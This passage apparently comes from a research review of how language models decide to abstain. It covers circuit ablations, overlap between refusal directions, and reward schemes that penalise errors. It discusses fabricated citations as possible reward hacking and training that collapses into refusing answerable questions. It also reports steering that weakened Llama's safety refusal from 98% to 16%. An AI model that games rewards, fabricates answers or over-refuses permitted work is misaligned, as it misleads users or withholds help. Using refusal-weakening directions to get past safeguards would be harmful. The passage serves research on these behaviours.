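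The second row is stranger because removing components that promote answers reduced abstentions, from about 51% of questions to 23%. Llama 8B lost nearly all of its abstentions, and only Gemma 4B changed mainly in the expected direction, toward abstaining more. Nguyen and colleagues call this counterintuitive and explain that these components maintain the separation between answerable and unanswerable questions. That accounts for the lower AUROC but not for the drop in abstentions, since a model without the separation could just as easily abstain on everything.

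One possible reason is that the class includes components that promote abstention when information is missing, like the second hypothetical component above. Removing them would make the model answer too often.

Removing these components might instead damage the model in a way that shows up in the margin as answering. Only 17 tokens count as abstaining, so a model that produces a nearly arbitrary first token will almost always seem to answer. In Llama 3B and Phi-4 mini, removing either class eliminated nearly all abstentions, which fits this explanation. The number of flips after random removals would help distinguish the two explanations. Some of the flip counts also need checking. In Llama 3B, 59.7% of all questions reportedly flipped from abstention to an answer, but its error rates imply that it had abstained on only about 54%.

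Amplifying the components had effects closer to what their labels predict. When Nguyen and colleagues multiplied the output of the answer-promoting components by up to 3, wrong abstentions fell from 32% of answerable questions to 21%, and unsupported answers rose from 30% of unanswerable questions to 42%. Amplifying the abstention-promoting components reduced unsupported answers to 20% and raised wrong abstentions to 42%. Damage to the models cannot easily explain a shift towards those 17 tokens, so the abstention-promoting components do seem to promote abstention. The evidence for the answer-promoting components is weaker, because both removing and amplifying them made the models answer more.

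Nguyen and colleagues also multiplied the components' outputs by 10, 100 and 1,000. Amplifying the answer-promoting components this much almost eliminated wrong abstentions, but amplifying the abstention-promoting ones did not eliminate unsupported answers. Nguyen and colleagues take this as evidence that the abstention-promoting components are too weak to guarantee abstention on their own.

The choice of tokens could produce the same asymmetry. Amplifying the output by 1,000 swamps the rest of the residual stream, so the first token may have little to do with the question. In seven of the ten models, amplifying by 3 lowered the rate of unsupported answers, but amplifying by 1,000 returned it to within about half a percentage point of its original value. A loss of coherence would explain this better than an inherently weak corrective signal.

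### Predicting when to abstain

Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small neural network to decide when a model should abstain, using the contributions of its circuit components. The network was right on 81.4% of test questions, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin. A similar network that used random components from outside the circuit scored 69.4%, about the same as the margin. A logistic regression on the circuit's contributions gained 10.6 points over the margin, nearly as much as the neural network's 12.2, so most of the improvement comes from using each contribution separately rather than from the network's complexity.

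The improvement came mostly from fewer wrong abstentions, which fell from 32% to 12.7% of answerable questions. The reported accuracies imply that unsupported answers fell only from about 30% to 25% of unanswerable questions. On KUQ they fell from about 35% to 8%, but on MuSiQue they rose from about 12% to 26%.

To test whether the policy generalises, they applied it without further training to two new benchmarks. It beat the sign of the margin for every model, by an average of 4.6 points on HotpotQA, where distracting passages replace the ones needed for the answer, and 9.1 points on SelfAware, which includes questions with no definite answer. They also tested two larger models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 35B, each of which needed a new circuit and a newly trained policy. On SelfAware, the new policies gained 15.3 points for Qwen but only 1.0 for Gemma.

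Part of the success on SelfAware may come from the wording of the questions. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, found that a classifier using only the words separated SelfAware's answerable questions from its unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.87. The unanswerable questions in KUQ and SelfAware probably have similar wording, since both sets include questions that nobody can answer. A policy trained on KUQ could succeed on SelfAware by detecting this type of question, even though its input comes from the model's components rather than the text.

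### What the components show about a default

The margin rises in the early layers, even on questions where the model finally abstains. If models started with a strong push to abstain that recognition only later removed, the margin should be low in those layers. This is evidence against a simple default of abstention, but a default could still exist if early components set it and late ones write it into the output.

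The gating procedure can't rule this out. Suppose a component contributes

v_k(x) = −c + s_k(x)

where c is a constant push towards abstention on every prompt and s_k(x) varies with the question. Then

diff_k = (−c + mean s_k on answerable questions) − (−c + mean s_k on unanswerable questions)

and c cancels out. If the component supplies only the constant push, diff_k is zero. It would probably fail the initial selection, and if it passed, gating would class it as irrelevant. This is an inference from the gradient, and Nguyen and colleagues don't draw it themselves. It assumes balanced batches and fixed values for the other gates. In practice, closing one gate can change what later components do, so gating might detect a constant push indirectly.

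The crude model of abstention shows how serious this is. The margin is the negative of the abstention score, so Model A, which abstains by default, and Model B, which answers by default, make these contributions to it:

| | Contribution on every question | Additional contribution | diff_k of the additional contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −2 | +3 if it recognises the entity | +3 |
| Model B | +1 | −3 if it does not recognise the entity | +3 |

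If a separate component supplied each contribution, each model would have one component that gating classed as irrelevant and one that it classed as answer-promoting, even though the two models have opposite defaults.

Removing the answer-promoting component would distinguish Model A, which would then abstain on everything, from Model B, which would answer everything. When Nguyen and colleagues removed this class of components from real models, most of the changes were from abstention to answering, as in Model B. At face value, this is the best evidence in their study about the sign of b, and it favours answering by default. But it depends on the models still working properly after the removal, and the effect on Llama 3B and Phi-4 mini makes that doubtful. The removed components might also have supplied part of the default.

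The circuit's margin had the same sign as the full margin on 90.7% of unanswerable questions and 86.2% of answerable ones. This also makes a large hidden push towards abstention from components outside the circuit less likely. If those components supplied one, the circuit alone would lean too far towards answering and would disagree with the full margin most often on unanswerable questions. A constant push could still come from the circuit's own components.

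It is also unclear how far these results apply to unfamiliar names. The account of Claude concerns whether the model recognises a person, which the three benchmarks mostly don't test. An unanswerable KUQ question can be about a well-known disease, and in SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue the model has to detect that the text it was given lacks the answer. A component that compares a question with a passage could contribute strongly to these decisions but play no part in declining to discuss Michael Batkin.

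The two abilities seem to overlap only partly. Wagner trained a probe on SelfAware in Gemma 2 2B, and it reached an AUROC of 0.76 on questions about real and nonexistent countries. A probe trained on the country questions reached 0.64 on SelfAware. Both beat chance, but a probe trained and tested on SelfAware reached 0.98. Models could therefore answer by default when a passage lacks the information and still abstain by default when they don't recognise a name.

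## Comparing "I don't know" with refusal on safety grounds

Knowledge-based and safety refusals are worded similarly, which suggests another explanation for the similar abstention signals in Claude, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. When researchers push a model towards abstention, they might be activating a general refusal pathway that safety training produces in nearly every chat model. The similarity would then show only that these models had all learned to refuse, not that they all abstain by default.

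The wording of a refusal may not show whether it comes from unfamiliarity or from safety training. When Ferrando and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B with an internal feature that marks unfamiliar entities, the model refused to give LeBron James's birthplace, but its mention of "personal details" sounds like a concern for privacy.

### Finding a direction by subtraction

Most of the studies that compare the two kinds of refusal use a method called difference-in-means. Researchers record the residual-stream vector x at the end of each prompt, for a set of prompts that the model should decline (D⁺) and a set that it should answer (D⁻). They then subtract one average from the other:

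r = (mean of x over D⁺) − (mean of x over D⁻)

Dividing r by its length gives a direction they can use for steering. They compare two directions by computing the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 if the directions are at right angles.

The subtraction keeps every average difference between the two sets, including irrelevant ones. Suppose that x is roughly the sum of a part a, which concerns abstention, and a part t, which concerns topic and wording. Then

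r = (mean a⁺ − mean a⁻) + (mean t⁺ − mean t⁻)

The second bracket may be large if the harmful prompts come from one dataset and the harmless ones from another. Matched prompts that differ in a single slot make it much smaller, because the rest of the wording cancels out.

Itai and colleagues compared two ways of computing directions in Qwen3-4B, one using matched pairs of prompts and the other using unrelated sets of prompts. They used both methods for three reasons to abstain: an ambiguous question, missing knowledge and a harmful request. For ambiguity, one matched pair was a question about when the film *Casino Royale* came out, with and without specifying the 2006 film. The directions from matched pairs had consistently larger effects on abstention for all three reasons.

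Even with matched prompts, replacing a real novel with an invented one changes both whether the model recognises the title and whether it is about to decline. The resulting direction therefore mixes unfamiliarity with the decision to abstain.

### A shared direction in matched prompts

Son and colleagues matched their prompts across the two kinds of refusal as well as within each kind. They built 213 sets of four prompts with the same topic and format. All four prompts in this example begin "How can I find the phone number for":

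| | Should decline | Should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | a character in the novel *The Lost City* | the Library of Congress |
| Safety | a named person who lives in my apartment building | my apartment building's management office |

Subtracting the prompts on the right from those on the left gives one shift in activations for knowledge-based refusal and another for safety refusal.

Developers usually train models to say "I don't know" and to refuse unsafe requests at different stages and with different data, so a difference between the two behaviours in an ordinary chat model could reflect its training history. Son and colleagues therefore retrained Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B under one protocol, first to decline questions beyond their knowledge and then to decline unsafe requests. Reversing the order raised Llama's refusal rate on the safe prompts in XSTest, a benchmark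 that includes harmless requests that look harmful, from 15.2% to 74.8%. The knowledge-first order also reduced Llama's wrong answers on TriviaQA from 19.8% to 12.0%, although its correct answers fell from 63.1% to 57.5%.

In the three original models and the three retrained ones, the cosine similarity between the two shifts was between 0.70 and 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. The similarity was slightly lower in the retrained models than in the originals, so the protocol did not create the overlap. The result also held in two newer models, Qwen3.5 9B (0.78) and Gemma 3 12B (0.72).

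Son and colleagues then split each shift, scaled to length 1, into a common part and a part specific to that kind of refusal. The common part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95, and the specific part 0.32 to 0.39. This makes the overlap look overwhelming, but both figures follow from the cosine c. The common direction lies halfway between the two shifts by definition, so

common part = √((1 + c)/2)

specific part = √((1 − c)/2)

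Two shifts at right angles to each other would still have a common part of 0.71.

Some of the overlap may come from the control prompts, which the models should answer. The instructions for writing them favoured public institutions in both the knowledge and safety sets. If p is the part of the activations that represents a public institution, then both shifts contain −p, which raises their cosine even if the refusals have nothing in common. Son and colleagues checked whether the shared templates explained their result, and found that the two kinds of control resembled each other more than the two kinds of refusal did. But one would also expect this if the controls shared a topic. They obtained a cosine of 0.76 in Qwen3.5 9B with a second set of 125 examples based on XSTest, so the overlap does not depend entirely on the original prompts.

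The choice of prompts may also have increased the overlap. The researchers kept a set only if all six models refused both prompts on the left and answered both on the right. This ensures the prompts produce the intended behaviour but excludes borderline cases, where the two kinds of refusal might look less alike.

### Asymmetric transfer and late specialisation

Son and colleagues trained one probe to detect safety refusals and another to detect knowledge-based refusals. The safety probe was right 80–86% of the time on knowledge prompts, but the knowledge probe was right only 58–63% of the time on safety prompts, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers infer that safety refusal relies more on the shared component, while knowledge-based refusal depends more on a later assessment of whether the model can answer.

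Another explanation is possible. The cosine between two shifts is the same in both directions, so it can't explain the asymmetry. The knowledge prompts contrast invented things with real ones, so a probe could succeed on them by detecting whether the target is real. That probe would do badly on the safety prompts, because their targets are real whether or not the model should answer.

The models also represent the two grounds for refusing differently. Son and colleagues took the knowledge-specific direction from the last layer and measured how far each shift pointed along it at every layer. Both values stayed close to zero through most of the network, then separated sharply near the end. In the retrained Llama, the common direction promoted words like "sorry" and "regret" and suppressed "yes" and "sure". The difference between the two shifts separated words about availability, such as "presently",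 from words like "illegal" and "privacy".

Based on this evidence, Son and colleagues propose that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. The late separation holds when the reference direction is taken from other layers. But the difference in probe transfer appears early in the network, so the model represents some information about the grounds well before it expresses them. The grounds could be separate from the start, with the model only later converting them into different words.

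Shared wording probably accounts for part of the common direction. The refusal-opening feature in Qwen3-1.7B is similarly tied to wording, since it mostly promotes the word "As". *Refuse without Refusal* divides each safety-training response into a stock refusal and a reason for refusing. In its experiments, the stock refusals made models rely on superficial cues to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If developers use the same stock phrases for ignorance and harm, models may learn one direction for producing those phrases. However, the shifts were most alike between a quarter and halfway through the network, which is rather early if they shared only wording.

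### Why the estimates of overlap disagree

Other studies have found much less overlap. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, incomplete requests and requests beyond the model's capabilities. It had no separate category for missing knowledge. In Gemma 2 9B, most cosine similarities between these directions were 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were close to zero.

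The lowest estimates of similarity come from a 2026 workshop paper, Aaliyan's *Two Refusals or One?*, which compared the directions for safety refusal and for abstention due to lack of knowledge at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The cosine similarity between them averaged 0.049, with a maximum of 0.183. At the layers where the safety direction was strongest, the cosine was −0.039 in Qwen3-8B and 0.123 in Gemma 2 9B.

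| Study | Grounds for refusing | Prompts | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | Knowledge and safety | Same template, similar controls | 0.70 to 0.79 |
| Joad and colleagues | 11 kinds | Mostly the same harmless prompts | Mostly 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Itai and colleagues | Knowledge and safety | Separate matched pairs | 0.190 |
| Itai and colleagues | Ambiguity and knowledge | Separate matched pairs | 0.163 |
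| Itai and colleagues | Ambiguity and safety | Separate matched pairs | 0.092 |
| Aaliyan | Knowledge and safety | Contrastive pairs | 0.049 on average |

Differences between models cannot explain the whole range, because the cosine for Gemma 2 9B was 0.71 in the study by Son and colleagues and 0.12 in Aaliyan's. The two studies used different prompts and chose layers differently. Son and colleagues reported the layer with the highest cosine, but even Aaliyan's highest value for Llama is far below theirs.

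Sharing a set of harmless prompts can produce a substantial cosine by itself. Suppose that v₁ and v₂ are the average activations for two kinds of refusal, and w is the average for the harmless prompts. If the three vectors are unrelated and equally long, then

cos(v₁ − w, v₂ − w) = |w|² / 2|w|² = 0.5

A cosine of 0.5 is in the middle of the range that Joad and colleagues found. The calculation assumes unrelated vectors of equal length, which real activations are not, but it shows that a cosine of 0.5 in this design need not indicate a common mechanism. Joad and colleagues also found that directions from different samples of the same category had cosines of at least 0.95, so the directions are stable, but the shared harmless prompts would affect every sample.

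*Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* provides more direct evidence that topic and format inflate these figures. The study compared the safety-refusal direction with a direction for impossible mathematics and code questions in 11 models. The average cosine between the two was 0.240 in the full residual stream, but fell to 0.087 when the researchers removed the main ways answerable prompts vary from the impossibility direction. They attribute most of the original overlap to topic, format and sentence structure. The remaining overlap is still 2 to 13 times what they measured for random directions.

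The cosines that Itai and colleagues report are also larger than chance. In Qwen3-4B, the directions for missing knowledge and safety had a cosine of 0.190, while random directions had cosines of about 0 ± 0.02 with the abstention directions, so the overlap is unlikely to be an accident. But only 3.6% of the squared length of one direction lies along the other (0.19² ≈ 0.036). The directions also came from different layers (19 for missing knowledge and 17 for safety), because the researchers chose the layers where steering had the most effect. Their data support a small common component between two otherwise distinct directions.

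These low figures may understate the overlap between actual refusals. Itai and colleagues computed the knowledge direction from questions on which the model should abstain, whether or not it did. If Qwen answered many of them, the direction would represent invented entities more than the decision to decline. Son and colleagues used only prompts that the models refused, so the decision to decline makes up more of the shift.

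Training can also affect how far the directions diverge. In *From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control* (2026), fine-tuning with special tokens for different categories of refusal gave each category a separable direction. Two models that refuse for the same reasons could therefore represent those reasons differently because their developers labelled the training data differently.

### Whether steering effects need shared circuitry

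The kinds of refusal look more alike when compared by the effects of steering than by the cosine similarities between their directions. Joad and colleagues used a test set on which the unsteered model refused exactly half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones. In Gemma 2 9B, steering along any of the 11 directions raised both refusal rates to at least 92%.

The directions did affect how Gemma refused. Steering along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person always produced refusals that cited its limits as an AI. Steering along the direction for incomplete requests mostly produced complaints that the request was unclear. The researchers also found a small core of sparse-autoencoder features common to many kinds of refusal, with other features specific to a style or topic.

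Near-universal refusal is a poor test of whether two directions act through the same mechanism, because it leaves little room for their effects to differ. It also raises doubts about the steering experiments on entity recognition, because the random features that Ferrando and colleagues used as a control cannot rule out an effect common to all refusal-related directions, including those unrelated to missing knowledge.

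Itai and colleagues found that steering for one reason to abstain could affect abstention for other reasons. The knowledge and safety directions each affected abstention for missing knowledge, ambiguity and safety. The ambiguity direction affected abstention for missing knowledge but not safety refusals. They asked Qwen, for example, who wrote the national anthem of Pineworth, a country that does not exist. The unsteered model replied that Pineworth was not a real nation. When they subtracted the ambiguity direction, the model said the novelist Stephen R. Donaldson wrote the anthem.

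Effects like this can occur without shared circuitry. If the cosine between two directions is c, a push of size m along one also moves the activations by mc along the other. Most of the reported results used m = 16, which gives:

| Directions | Cosine | Movement along the other direction |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and safety | 0.190 | 3.0 |
| Ambiguity and knowledge | 0.163 | 2.6 |
| Ambiguity and safety | 0.092 | 1.5 |

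Itai and colleagues tested strengths from 2 upwards and reported noticeable effects even at low strengths. A movement of 3 could therefore change the model's behaviour even if missing knowledge and harm act through separate mechanisms.

The calculation is symmetric, so it cannot explain why the safety direction affected ambiguous questions but the ambiguity direction did not affect harmful ones. The reason may be that a small movement could easily change Qwen's reply to an ambiguous question but would probably not make it answer a harmful request. Qwen refused every harmful prompt without steering, and from the middle layers onward the gap between harmful and harmless prompts was wider than the other two gaps.

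A small cosine between the knowledge and safety directions does not rule out shared circuitry either. A later layer could compute a single refusal score by adding the activity along two directions at right angles, one for knowledge and one for safety. The cosine between them would be zero, but both kinds of refusal would depend on the same score, and steering along either direction would raise it.

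Aaliyan's interventions suggest that safety refusal and abstention for lack of knowledge do not depend entirely on a common direction. Weakening safety refusal in Llama 3.1 8B reduced its rate from 98% to 16%, while abstention for lack of knowledge went from 82% to 88%, which was not a statistically significant change. The two behaviors could still share a later stage, because the knowledge signal would still reach it. Evidence that abstention can be weakened without affecting safety refusal is limited, since intervening on the knowledge direction had only a weak effect. Llama may not use that direction to abstain, in which case the direction's low cosine similarity with safety refusal is little evidence about the actual mechanism.

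Itai and colleagues repeated their steering experiments on Llama 3.2 3B and again found that stronger steering had larger effects. They report cosines only for Qwen3-4B, so the Llama results support the existence of abstention directions in a second model but don't show how much those directions overlap.

### What a shared pathway would mean for the default

None of these designs tests whether abstaining or answering is a model's default, because subtraction removes anything that is the same on every prompt. In the crude model of abstention, the default b cancels out when we subtract the score for a recognised entity from the score for an unrecognised one:

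(b + u) − (b − k) = u + k

This difference is 3 for both Model A and Model B, despite their opposite defaults. Similarly, if harm adds h to the score, harmful and harmless prompts differ by h, whatever the value of b. The knowledge and safety directions could therefore be identical or at right angles in a model with either default.

Joad and colleagues' search for features has the same limitation. They adapted Ferrando and colleagues' separation score, so a feature active on every chat prompt scores zero. Steering does not reveal the default either, as in the earlier studies.

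If "I don't know" and safety refusals shared a pathway that every chat prompt activated, and only recognising an entity could inhibit it, chat models would refuse to write a poem about rain, because the request contains no name to recognise. They readily write such poems, so if the pathway is shared, either ordinary requests inhibit refusal in some other way, the default push is too weak to cause refusal by itself, or the default applies only to questions of fact. The Claude experiments used four names and do not distinguish between these possibilities.

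## How abstention is trained in

Claude 3.5 Haiku guessed a sport for Michael Batkin only when completing a sentence. The chat versions of Gemma 2 reuse features that formed before assistant training. If pretraining supplies the familiarity signals and later training determines how a model uses them, whether it abstains by default should depend on how its developer trains the assistant.

### Why base models guess

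In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their explanation begins with the aim of pretraining, which is to match the distribution of ordinary text. Text that mentions someone's birthday nearly always gives a date, so a model that matches the text will give one too. If it has no information about the person, it will be right about once in 365 attempts. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would match the text very poorly.

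To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues compare generating statements with classifying them. Suppose that someone draws half of a set of statements from the training distribution, which contains only valid statements, and picks the other half at random from a set E of plausible errors. Any base model can serve as a classifier for this set: it accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. The rate at which the model generates errors then has a lower bound:

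err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err_iiv is the error rate of the "Is-It-Valid" classifier and |V| is the number of valid statements. The term δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their true probability in the training distribution.

Both kinds of classifier mistake lead to errors in the generated text. If the classifier accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above 1/|E| and will sometimes produce it. If it rejects a valid statement, a calibrated model still gives the rejected statements about as much probability in total as the training text does. Very little of that probability can go to valid statements when errors greatly outnumber them, so most of it goes to errors. A birthday, for example, has 364 wrong dates for each right one.

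Birthdays also follow no pattern for a model to learn, so it can only memorise them. For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. The idea comes from Alan Turing, who used the share of a sample that occurs only once to estimate how likely the next draw is to be something new. The exact bound subtracts a few correction terms, but with 364 wrong dates and a billion training examples, the terms unrelated to calibration total only about one percentage point.

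Hallucination is still avoidable. A program could answer a fixed set of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary for general readers, also notes that language models can abstain when uncertain. The bound implies only that a model that never errs must be badly calibrated in the sense of δ, and pretraining discourages that.

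In the crude model of abstention, a language model abstains if its score is above zero. Given the argument about pretraining, the default b probably starts well below zero.

### Why right-or-wrong grading preserves the guesses

Later training could teach a model to abstain instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to do this thoroughly, because most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% confident in its best guess scores 0.3 on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining, and guessing remains the better strategy at any confidence above zero.

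They propose that each test should state a confidence threshold t in its instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for an error. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the preprint lists it as 2, but the formula gives 3). The same guess then has an expected score of

0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8

so it is better to abstain. For a model with confidence c, the expected score of an answer is c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when c is above t.

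| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 30% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong grading) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but its rubric may still rank an abstention below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. They want to change the main benchmarks rather than add more tests for hallucination, because a model that did well on the new tests by abstaining would still score worse on all the others.

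The argument is weakest in its step from benchmarks to training. Benchmark scores influence which methods and models a developer keeps, but this influence is less direct than that of a reward during training. Vempala, a co-author of the work, describes it as "entirely theoretical" in his talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses this sort of grading directly. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and typically receives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A guess can never score worse than an abstention, but it also can't score better when the model has no chance of being right, as with a question about an invented person. RLVR can therefore discourage abstention on such questions only if the habit of guessing carries over from questions where guesses sometimes succeed.

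### Whether incentives explain the behaviour

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026), a preregistered study, tested the incentive account on real models. It compared twelve checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from three series of open models, covering base models, supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The 900 questions were about law, science and medicine. A third called for citations to well-known works, a third for citations to real but obscure ones, and a third had no correct citation.

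Fabrication rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% after further training. Asking for citations raised fabrication sharply in the later checkpoints but not in the base models, a difference of 47.8 points. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length alone does not explain the increase. For citations, later training therefore seems to add to the problem rather than merely fail to remove guesses left over from pretraining.

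This does not establish that rewards are the cause. A model probably can't cite either an obscure work or a nonexistent one, so if it fabricates only because it can't retrieve the reference, it should behave similarly in both cases. Naboulsi predicted instead that training would increase fabrication most where it is most tempting, but this did not happen, even with three more checkpoints added. Ordinary instruction-following could explain the main result, because a model that has learned to do as users ask will supply citations on request. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, and that settling the question would require changing the reward during training.

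An AI judge looked up each citation online and tended to label real works as fabricated when its searches worked badly, so some of the fabrication rates are upper bounds. Only one person checked the judge's labels.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) ran an experiment relevant to the remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, they told 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi-K2, that they could abstain and that they would lose between 1 and 100 points for each wrong answer. The questions covered school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. Whatever the penalty, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the answers wrong. With a penalty of 100, answering is worthwhile only above 99% confidence. A model that answered every question and got 10% wrong would average −9.1 points per question, while one that always abstained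 would score 0.

Stating a threshold therefore did little to help these models. Kalai and colleagues could reply that their proposal is meant to change what developers optimise for, and that developers had not optimised these models for such tests. Still, the result suggests that low abstention is not just a sensible response to instructions.

*AbstentionBench*, however, reports that a system prompt describing when a model should abstain increased abstention without much loss of precision. The two results are compatible because a model can follow that prompt by recognising a type of question, such as one with a false premise, whereas a numerical penalty requires it to compare its confidence with a threshold.

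### What developers disclose

The clearest public description of how abstention is trained in is section 4.3.6 of Meta's Llama 3 report, which covers the factuality stage. Kazei credits this stage with Llama's stronger signals of correctness. According to Kazei, Meta probed the model's knowledge to find questions it answered confidently but wrongly, then generated refusals for those questions. The passage that Ferrando and colleagues quote from Google's Gemma 2 report is less specific because it omits how Google chose the questions.

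The Qwen3 report describes no comparable stage, which would fit Qwen's reluctance to abstain, but technical reports leave out a lot, so this is weak evidence about what Alibaba did. Anthropic's studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku describe the mechanism but not the training data or rewards that produced it, so we can't tell whether the "can't answer" features came from examples of refusals, from a reward, or from training the Assistant character to be cautious.

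Meta's choice of questions matters for the mechanism because a question that a model gets confidently wrong will often be about something it recognises, like the question to Claude about Andrej Karpathy's papers. Suppose that every recognised entity scores −1 in the crude model, whether or not the language model knows the fact in question. Raising b by 2 would then make the language model abstain even when it knows the fact. To abstain only when it lacks the fact, it needs some other signal, such as one that predicts whether its answer will be correct. Llama 3.2 3B had the strongest signal of this kind in Kazei's study, but it also refused most PopQA questions, so Meta's training may have both raised b and given the model such a signal.

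Fine-tuning models to abstain goes back at least to R-Tuning, a method published in 2024. A recurring problem is that the models also give fewer correct answers. When Son and colleagues retrained Llama 3 8B, for instance, it gave fewer correct answers as well as fewer wrong ones.

Fine-tuning a model on facts that are new to it can also increase hallucination. Kalai and colleagues cite an experiment in which such training reduced hallucination at first and later increased it. One plausible reason is that examples of confident answers to questions the model can't answer teach it to answer confidently without knowledge. If so, a developer could weaken abstention without including any examples that explicitly discourage it.

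### Changing the reward

Mohamadi and colleagues tested whether changing the reward in RLVR would change how often a model abstains. In their method, Reinforced Hesitation, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points. The method applies Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule to training. A model that maximises its expected reward should answer when its confidence is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for λ = 1 and 91% for λ = 10.

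The first experiments used logic puzzles about an island where each inhabitant either always lies or always tells the truth, and the solver has to work out which. Each puzzle had five to seven inhabitants, with 80,000 puzzles for training and 10,000 for testing. The main training runs of Qwen3-1.7B differed only in the penalty, apart from small adjustments needed to control the format at λ = 0.

| Penalty λ | Wrong answers | Abstention |
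|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 15% | Near zero |
| 1, 2 or 5 | Under 2% | 5–10% on easy puzzles, 60–95% on hard ones |
| 10 | Under 1% | About 10% on easy puzzles, over 95% on hard ones |
| 20 | None | Universal |

Kazei proposes that the same model, Qwen3-1.7B, answers by default. A few hundred training steps with a different reward were enough to make it abstain frequently, so pretraining and architecture do not fix its readiness to answer. However, the puzzles differ from factual questions. The prompt told the model that it could abstain, and the model worked through each puzzle before deciding. It may have learned to notice that its reasoning had failed, which would not necessarily affect how it responds to an unfamiliar name.

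On difficult mathematics problems, a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, showed a more gradual trade-off:

| Penalty λ | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 89% | 11.4% | Near zero |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | About 6% |
| 10 | About 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

With a penalty of 1, the model's correct answers fell by about one percentage point and its wrong answers by five. Raising the penalty to 10 reduced correct answers by another 25 points and wrong answers by only another 3.5. This is still worthwhile if a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a correct answer does good, but most users of a general assistant would probably call it over-refusal. Mohamadi and colleagues found a similar trade-off on medical questions, including a set they had not used for training.

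They also trained a single model on varying penalties, stating the current penalty in each prompt. The model abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but the effect was weak, and it did not match the models trained on one fixed penalty. This result counts against the proposal of Kalai and colleagues more than the test of existing models does, because this model's training rewarded it for taking the stated penalty into account.

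Training can also reward abstention directly. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention r, abstaining is the better choice whenever the chance of being right is below r. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested abstention rewards on several models and datasets, including competition mathematics. Moderate rewards substantially reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, especially in larger models. Training the models on examples of abstention first could also help them abstain when they should, if done carefully.

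### How an error penalty can teach general refusal

Even under a very high penalty, a model that can solve some puzzles almost every time should still answer those, so the penalty alone does not explain the collapse at λ = 20. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how training could overshoot the best policy and leave a model refusing questions it can answer. This is also the most detailed account of how training could create a positive default.

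Suppose that a model answers with probability σ(v), where σ is the logistic function and v is the model's inclination to answer. In their simplified model,

v = c₄φ + c₀

where φ is a signal between 0 and 1 that carries information about whether the model will be right, c₄ is the weight on that signal, and c₀ is the same for every question. Lowering c₀ pushes the model towards abstention everywhere, just as raising b does.

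If the model has a probability q of being right, the expected gain from answering is

m(q) = q − λ(1 − q)

If λ = 3 and the model has a 90% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 10% chance on the other half, the expected gain from answering is +0.6 on the first half and −2.6 on the second, an average of −1. If the model starts out equally likely to answer every question, training will lower c₀, and the model will become less likely to answer even the first half, where the expected gain is positive.

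Further training could correct this by strengthening the signal that distinguishes the two halves. But the model's inclination to answer a given question changes at a rate proportional to

σ′(v) · [m(q) − β(v − v₀)]

where σ′(v) equals the probability of answering times the probability of abstaining. The second term in the brackets is an anchor that developers commonly add to keep a model close to its starting point v₀, and β is its strength. At an answer rate of 88%, σ′(v) is about 0.106. At 1% it is about 0.0099, so learning is more than ten times slower. This makes intuitive sense, because a model that hardly ever answers hardly ever gets rewarded for a correct answer. The anchor ought to pull the model back, but it shrinks by the same factor.

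Someone watching the training run could miss the problem because the average reward seems to improve steadily. It starts below zero, because the model makes many heavily penalized errors, and rises towards zero as the model stops answering.

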